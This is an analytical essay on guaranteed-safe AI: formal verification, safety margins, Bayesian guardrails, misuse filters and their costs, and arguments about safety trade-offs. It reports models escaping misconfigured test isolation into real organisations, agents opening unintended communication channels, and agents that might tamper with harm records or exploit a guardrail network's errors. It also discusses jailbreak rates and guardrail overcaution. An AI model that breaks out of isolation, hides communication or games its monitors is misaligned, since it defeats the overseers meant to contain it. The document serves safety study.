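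*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises the largest effort so far, OSS-Verify, by Anthropic and a company called Theorem. Many open-source libraries come with a fuzz harness, a short program that feeds the library random data to see whether it crashes. OSS-Verify turns each harness into a theorem that the harness never crashes on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude then writes the proof, and an independent program checks it. The project has covered 239 harnesses in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, three times as many as the 2009 proof of seL4, although the number of machine-written lines may be a poor measure of difficulty.

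Lim and colleagues show how such a proof can miss a serious bug. In their example, a library lets a program open a block of data, read from it in pieces and close it. The harness reads only once. Suppose the block has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The second time, the library should return the 24 bytes that remain, but it checks the request against the full 64, so it copies 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end of the data. The theorem about the harness is still true because the bug can't appear on a first read.

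Lim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it. They propose a harness that tries every legal sequence of calls. AI agents wrote such harnesses for 29 libraries, and the researchers checked them by hand. Proving theorems about the harnesses is harder, and the researchers leave that as a challenge for others. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified, also finds that specifying the software correctly is now the hard part.

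Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to obey. The model found eight by writing informal correctness proofs when it had to work out the rule itself, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rule. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of a specification, because the researchers chose each rule knowing which bug broke it, so by giving the model the rule they would also have told it where to look.

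Proving is not a solved problem, however. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write and verify 43 software projects in Lean. The best agent completed 27, and ten were not completed by any agent. Ye and colleagues had reviewed the specifications and reference code by hand but missed several errors, which they found when they let agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. AI can therefore help find some bad specifications, but this method wouldn't find the one in the library example, because a theorem about reading once is possible to satisfy.

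AI also makes mistakes when it models something that already exists. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written models of system code often leave out important behaviour and include states that the system never reaches. Leaving out behaviour is more dangerous because it can allow a proof of a guarantee that the real system doesn't meet, while including impossible states only makes a proof harder to find. These agents could read and run the code they were modelling, but an agent modelling a virus would have no such source.

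For software, specification is becoming the main difficulty, although large projects are still hard to prove correct. For the physical world, the main difficulty is still modelling, as it was before 2026. The results above show that AI is extremely good at reasoning from premises, but they are little evidence either way about whether it will soon supply accurate premises about biology or human behaviour.

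In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to work on this side of the problem. The programme, which Dalrymple designed, aimed to build the tools that guaranteed safe AI requires, including a common mathematical language in which experts from different fields could write world models and specifications. Easy access to automated proving makes such a language more useful, because experts who can state a claim precisely may no longer have to prove it themselves.

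### A false assumption about isolation

An assumption can fail even when the adversary does nothing clever. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during tests of hacking ability, some of its models had broken into three real organisations. The tests were supposed to be isolated from the outside world, but someone had configured the isolation wrongly.

Even if Anthropic had first proved that a model on a test network with no internet connection cannot affect any outside computer, the models would still have reached the three organisations. The theorem would have been true, but the barrier everyone was relying on was not properly in place. In the same month, by contrast, OpenAI's agents had found a way to communicate that nobody had intended.

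Mistakes of this kind are among the easier ones to prevent. Before each test, a program could try to reach the internet from inside the network and cancel the test if it succeeded. The seL4 project's security proofs also depend on correct configuration, so its developers wrote a program that sets up the system at startup from a description of which components may communicate. For some versions of the kernel, they have proved that this program works. An engineer could still write the wrong description, but it is much shorter than the system and easier to check.

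### Who can find the gaps

Human attackers can already exploit many of these gaps. A misconfigured network takes no special skill to exploit, and a bug in boot code or a device driver takes only the skills that professional hackers have. Rowhammer was a surprising discovery but is now a published technique. A state can tamper with chips during manufacture, which few criminals could do. Omohundro thinks that "often weak models suffice" for most human attackers, since people rarely look for flaws in the physics of a device when they can steal a password.

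AI is making ordinary attackers more capable. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs without being told the rules, while the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. A specialist might once have spent months looking for a flaw like the one in Caliptra. Anyone who rents a strong model can now search the unverified code around a proof at little cost, so designers should expect even unskilled attackers to find mistakes there.

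Other gaps are likely to matter only against a stronger adversary, one that understands the system much better than its designers do. Such an adversary might discover another effect like Rowhammer before any engineer did, design a molecule that behaves in a way no biologist has described, or look for a flaw that several independent proof checkers share.

Designers can check the assumptions they have written down, for example by testing a network card, inspecting a chip or verifying the boot code, but they can't test for an effect that hasn't occurred to anyone. Omohundro would like infrastructure to detect when someone is pushing it outside the conditions in which its models are valid, and to allow updates as knowledge improves. Both would help against an adversary that probes slowly and leaves traces. When engineers can't model an effect, they usually overbuild, for example by using a thicker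 beam than their calculations require.

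## Safety margins and what they cost in capability

In engineering, a safety margin is the strength a structure has beyond what its expected load requires. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry about 100 tonnes of traffic might design it to hold 400, in case the lorries are heavier or the steel is weaker than expected. For an AI system, the margin is the distance between what people allow the system to do and the point at which they expect harm. A wider margin makes the system less useful because it is allowed to do less.

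Suppose the heaviest load on a bridge each day follows a bell curve with an average of 100 tonnes and a standard deviation of 20. If the bridge holds 200 tonnes, traffic will overload it about once in 9,500 years. But a saboteur could overload it tomorrow by parking eleven 20-tonne lorries on it. If the engineers made the bridge twice as strong, he would need 21 lorries. The margin protects against ordinary traffic because very heavy loads are rare, and their rarity doesn't help when someone chooses the load.

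To stop him, the engineers have to design for the heaviest load he could apply. If the bridge has room for only 30 of these lorries, a strength of 600 tonnes is enough, however determined he is. He could still cut a cable, which a margin for weight doesn't cover.

### A gate with a margin

Consider a gate that estimates the chance that an action will cause a disaster, multiplies it by an uncertainty factor k, and allows the action only if the result is at most 10^−4. Suppose the estimated risks of useful actions run from 10^−8 to 10^−2, with equal numbers of actions in each of the six factors of ten. With k = 1, the gate allows the lowest four of the six, or 67% of useful actions. In general it allows a share of (4 − log₁₀ k)/6, for k between 1 and 10,000:

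| k | Highest estimated risk allowed | Useful actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−4 | 67% |
| 10 | 10^−5 | 50% |
| 100 | 10^−6 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 10^−7 | 17% |

The right k depends on how far the estimates can fall below the true risk, and on who is choosing the actions. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 estimates are at most three times too low, but the last is 1,000 times too low. If an honest user picks actions without regard to these errors, k = 3 keeps the true risk within the limit 99.9% of the time, and the gate allows 59% of useful actions. An adversary would look for the bad estimates, and with k = 3 could get the gate to allow an action with a true risk of about 3%. Preventing that requires k = 1,000, and the gate then allows 17% of useful actions.

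A person who can make only ten attempts, with no idea where the errors are, has about a 1% chance of hitting one. With 10,000 attempts, which an AI system could make for him, he is almost certain to hit one. A superintelligence might find an error on its first attempt by working out where the estimates are weakest. The designer therefore needs a proved limit on the largest error, and without one no value of k is large enough. The gate becomes stricter in the same way if it allows for everything a person might do, rather than what he probably will do.

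A better world model could recover much of the lost capability. If engineers reduced the largest possible error from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10, the gate could safely allow 50% of useful actions instead of 17%. These percentages count every action equally, though, and the riskier actions may be more valuable. A gate that allowed half of a laboratory's experiments might block every experiment that could lead to a new drug.

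### A guardrail that listens to pessimists

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a way to derive the margin from data. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world. One of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee always acts on its most pessimistic member's estimate, it can't underestimate the true risk. But a large committee will usually include someone who thinks any given action is deadly, so the committee needs a rule for ignoring implausible theories.

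Their rule ranks the theories by their probability given the data so far. It then keeps each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The first two put the risk of an action at 0.1%, and the third puts it at 50%. With α = 5%, the rule drops the third theory and the estimated risk is 0.1%. With α = 0.5%, it keeps all three and the estimate is 50%. A plain weighted average would give about 0.6%.

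Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the rule has at least a 1 − δ chance of never dropping the true theory. If the true theory is never dropped, the highest risk estimate among the surviving theories is at least as high as the true risk, at every step and for every action. A gate needs this kind of guarantee against an adversary because the guarantee doesn't depend on which action the agent proposes. They also prove a simpler version for independent samples from a fixed source, but it holds only after enough data have arrived, and an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns doesn't produce independent samples.

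The test used a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had a visible list of ten 0s and 1s, and the machine had a hidden list of the same length. An arm's average reward was the number of places where both lists had a 1, and each pull added random noise. If a reward exceeded a set threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the arms with the highest average reward were also the most dangerous. An agent had up to 25 pulls to collect as much reward as it could, and a guardrail blocked any pull whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a limit C.

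Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, the results depended heavily on α:

- With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more, up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early explosions began to reduce its earnings.
- With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward.
- With α in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain weighted average, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward.

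Bengio and colleagues also tried a guardrail that used the true risks. It prevented nearly all explosions when C was small enough, but not at C = 0.1. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls has a 93% chance of an explosion (1 − 0.9^25). With a limit of 1% per pull, the chance would be at most 22%.

The theorem applies only at the cautious end of this range. The hidden list had 2^10, or 1,024, possible values, all equally likely at the start. Being 95% sure of never dropping the true one requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. If α is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. The estimates were still at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem required, but a large α usually gave too low an estimate for pulls with a true risk of 50%, and an adversary would look for those pulls.

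The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the bound gives no guarantee if the true theory isn't on the list, and that checking whether it is on the list amounts to the original problem of getting the world model right. This is a serious objection for a system that acts in the open world. A designer could try to avoid it by including every possible computer program as a theory and giving longer programs lower starting probabilities, such as 2^−1,000 for one of 1,000 bits. But if the true theory were that long, α would have to be less than 10^−302. Even if anyone could do the calculation, the guardrail would have to take into account almost every theory that fitted the data, including many in which harmless actions are fatal. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and have no limit on how much it would hamper an agent.

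Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Until someone tampers, "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well, so both theories are kept if α is small enough. If the "harm occurred" theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. However, a practical version would need a neural network to estimate the probabilities, and they warn that an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

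### What misuse filters cost

The safety tax is the money, time or capability given up to make a system safer. It has fallen quickly for filters against misuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a filter from 2025 that reduced the success rate of a set of advanced jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The security company NeuralTrust reports that the filter used 23.7% more computing power and raised wrongful refusals by 0.38 percentage points, an increase Anthropic found was not statistically significant.

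The next version, which Anthropic describes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), has two stages. A probe that uses very little computing power reads the model's internal activity during every exchange, and a classifier that uses more examines only the exchanges the probe flags. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* puts that share at about 5.5%. If the classifier used a fifth as much computing power as the model, running it on 5.5% of exchanges would add 1.1% to the model's computing power use. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an actual increase of about 1%.

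The new filter refuses 0.05% of real traffic. United Nations University describes this as a fall from 0.38%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the earlier one measured the increase in refusals over an unfiltered model. A table on the website of OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, lists the previous generation's refusal rate as 0.073%, which would make the reduction about a third.

Even with an average this low, the filter could refuse a few people often. If one exchange in a thousand were about sensitive biology, and all the refusals fell on those exchanges, the filter would refuse half of them. A virologist might then find the model useless, even though most customers would never notice the filter.

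In about 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found no universal jailbreak of the new filter and roughly one high-risk vulnerability per 198,000 attempts. This is impressive for so small a loss of capability, but it is a test result and puts no upper limit on what a better attacker could do. Existing methods that come with proofs, such as FlashProve and the proved limit on leaked information, reduce capability far more.

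### Safety, trust and AGI

Some costs may be unavoidable. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title, which they define as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

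In the simplest version of the proof, a system A decides whether programs always stop. We write a program G that runs A to check whether G itself always stops. If A outputs yes, G runs forever. If A outputs anything else, G stops at once. A safe system can't output yes, because that answer would be false. G therefore stops, and anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines. Since a person can solve this problem and A can't, A isn't an AGI.

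Retraining A to recognise G doesn't help, because we can write a new program that calls the retrained system. Allowing A to give probabilities doesn't help either. If its probabilities must be within 0.25 of the truth and it always finishes running, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but on which A has to abstain. The theorem also doesn't depend on programs that might run forever. For any number of steps T, there is a program that people can easily prove won't stop within T steps, but A can't safely give that answer without running for nearly T steps itself.

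The conclusion that a safe, trusted system can't be an AGI depends heavily on the definition of AGI. Suppose the program G emails Alice instead of the AI system A, and runs forever if she replies that it will stop. If Alice never makes false claims, she can't say yes, while Bob, who trusts her, can prove that G stops. By this standard Alice isn't generally intelligent, and neither is Bob, since a similar program could email him. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than AI in general, and they acknowledge that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

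Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of safety is also unusual, since a system that truthfully told a poisoner which poison to use would count as safe. The theorem means only that a gate must sometimes refuse a harmless program. An attacker who submitted G would get a refusal, which does no damage. These refusals could matter if AI systems often had to verify software that consults them, which Panigrahy and Sharan think may become plausible, but for most purposes the loss of capability looks very small.

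### Can verified systems compete?

A safety tax also matters because rivals may avoid it. Suppose a company spends six months verifying a model while the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated for hacking tasks. By the time the company releases its model, its rivals' newest models will handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. Both customers and misusers may switch to those models.

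In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, supports verified software but argues that it can't replace general AI. He calls such a replacement "uncompetitive" because he doesn't expect explicitly written programs to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. People would still want AI for those tasks, and someone would still have to make it safe. He also thinks relying on AI tools that only answer questions is unstable, because a user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for a robot's best next action and sending the answer to the robot.

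Dalrymple and colleagues believe guaranteed safe AI can remain competitive. They argue that developers can spread the cost of world models and specifications over many systems. If a model of the electricity grid cost $100 million and a thousand AI systems used it, each system's share would be $100,000. seL4's developers expected a similar saving on a second kernel.

They also argue that short deployment periods make verification easier. If a world model's uncertainty about a robot's position starts at a millimetre and doubles at every step, it reaches about a metre after ten steps and about a kilometre after twenty. A proof may therefore be possible for ten steps but hopeless for twenty. A system that runs for a thousand steps instead of a million can also have about a thousand times the error rate per step for the same total risk.

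Restarting the system a thousand times would bring back almost all the risk, unless people used the breaks to remeasure the robot's position, correct the model and undo any damage. A short deployment also does little to contain an AI system that can leave something behind, such as a hidden program or an employee it has persuaded, so the specification would have to cover what happens after the system has stopped.

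The remaining suggestion is a backup system. Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot, and a simple controller brakes whenever the robot gets too close to something. Engineers then need to verify the controller and its brakes, but not the network. Ignoring delays, a robot moving at speed v and decelerating at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If v is 2 m/s and a is 2 m/s², that distance is one metre. If a wet floor might make the brakes a quarter as effective, the robot needs four metres, or has to halve its speed to stop within one. If someone might pour oil on the floor, there may be no speed that is both safe and useful.

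The example also shows that the two sides are partly discussing different proposals. Hatfield-Dodds criticises replacing machine learning with verified software, while the backup controller lets the robot keep its neural network and most of its speed. The controller would still work if a question-answering tool in a loop replaced the network. But a backup needs a safe state to return to, such as the robot standing still. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and nobody can take back advice that a person has already read.

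Hatfield-Dodds seems right that verified systems won't compete soon on tasks such as giving advice or open-ended research, where nobody can write a good specification. Automation that makes proofs easier to produce doesn't solve that problem. Dalrymple and colleagues have the better case where people can specify the harm and a safe fallback exists. A law imposing the same requirements on every company would remove much of the disadvantage within one country, though not between countries.

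### The argument that safety measures increase danger

So far the drawback of safety has been lost capability. *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) raises the opposite worry, that safety measures may let AI become more powerful before it fails. In its example, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will improve her grip and help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

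Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

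If the damage AI could do doubled every year, a measure that delayed the first failure by three years would make that failure eight times as bad. This argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a reply they call optimism, which rejects the first premise because safety might improve fast enough to prevent the failure. They answer that safety has to rely on fallible people and devices, and that precision is much harder than destruction, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard takes more skill than hitting something at random. They argue that if safety and danger stay roughly level, a brief lapse will eventually allow a disaster, which will be worse the later it comes.

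How fast safety would have to improve depends on how fast the potential damage grows. If the yearly risk of failure starts at 1% and halves every year, failure isn't certain. But if the damage from a failure doubles every year, the expected damage stays the same each year, so the total grows steadily until the damage can't get any worse. If the risk instead fell by two-thirds every year, the expected damage would shrink each year, and the total would never exceed three times the first year's. Proofs could help because they don't have to approach perfection gradually, though the people who choose the specification and build the hardware may still make mistakes.

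Another reply is mitigation, which means expecting failures and trying to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs. But they argue that undoing damage takes even more precision than preventing it, and that mitigation could make the timing of failures less predictable. Suppose damage starts at 1 unit in year 0 and doubles every year. A failure that is certain to happen in year 5 does 32 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to happen in year 3 or year 7, the average damage is 68 units, although the average date is the same. They concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage, like handles on a rock face that a falling climber can grab.

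The last group of replies, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, considers what happens after the first failure. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it means that the first successful attack kills 15 times as many people, but it still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree that we should save the village. They answer that AI may be different, because an early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a later one, and because AI that seems safe may attract investment that brings the final disaster sooner.

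Holists can also reply that people learn from failures and may learn more from worse ones. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if safety measures make the first failure worse, the same reasoning applies to every later failure. But people can also learn from failures much smaller than Cappelen and colleagues' threshold of 10,000 deaths. For example, OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody had to remove existing safeguards for it to learn from the attack.

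The argument is weakest against filters for human misuse. People who misuse AI are more like the terrorist with several targets, since stopping one attack usually saves lives without making the next one worse. The argument is stronger against safeguards for a superintelligence, because there may be no chance to recover from the first failure. It is stronger still if the only safeguard works on weak systems but will probably fail on strong ones, because a company that trusted it might keep building more powerful models until the safeguard failed.

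The third premise fails for measures that limit power directly. If chips need a regulator's approval to keep working, AI may be less powerful when it first fails than it would have been without the measure. Cappelen and colleagues mention restrictions on hardware and bans on some kinds of research as possible consequences of their argument. Such a limit is also a safety margin, since it keeps AI below the level at which a failure would be catastrophic. To set it well, people would have to know roughly where that level is. The limit also rules out everything that more powerful AI could have done safely.
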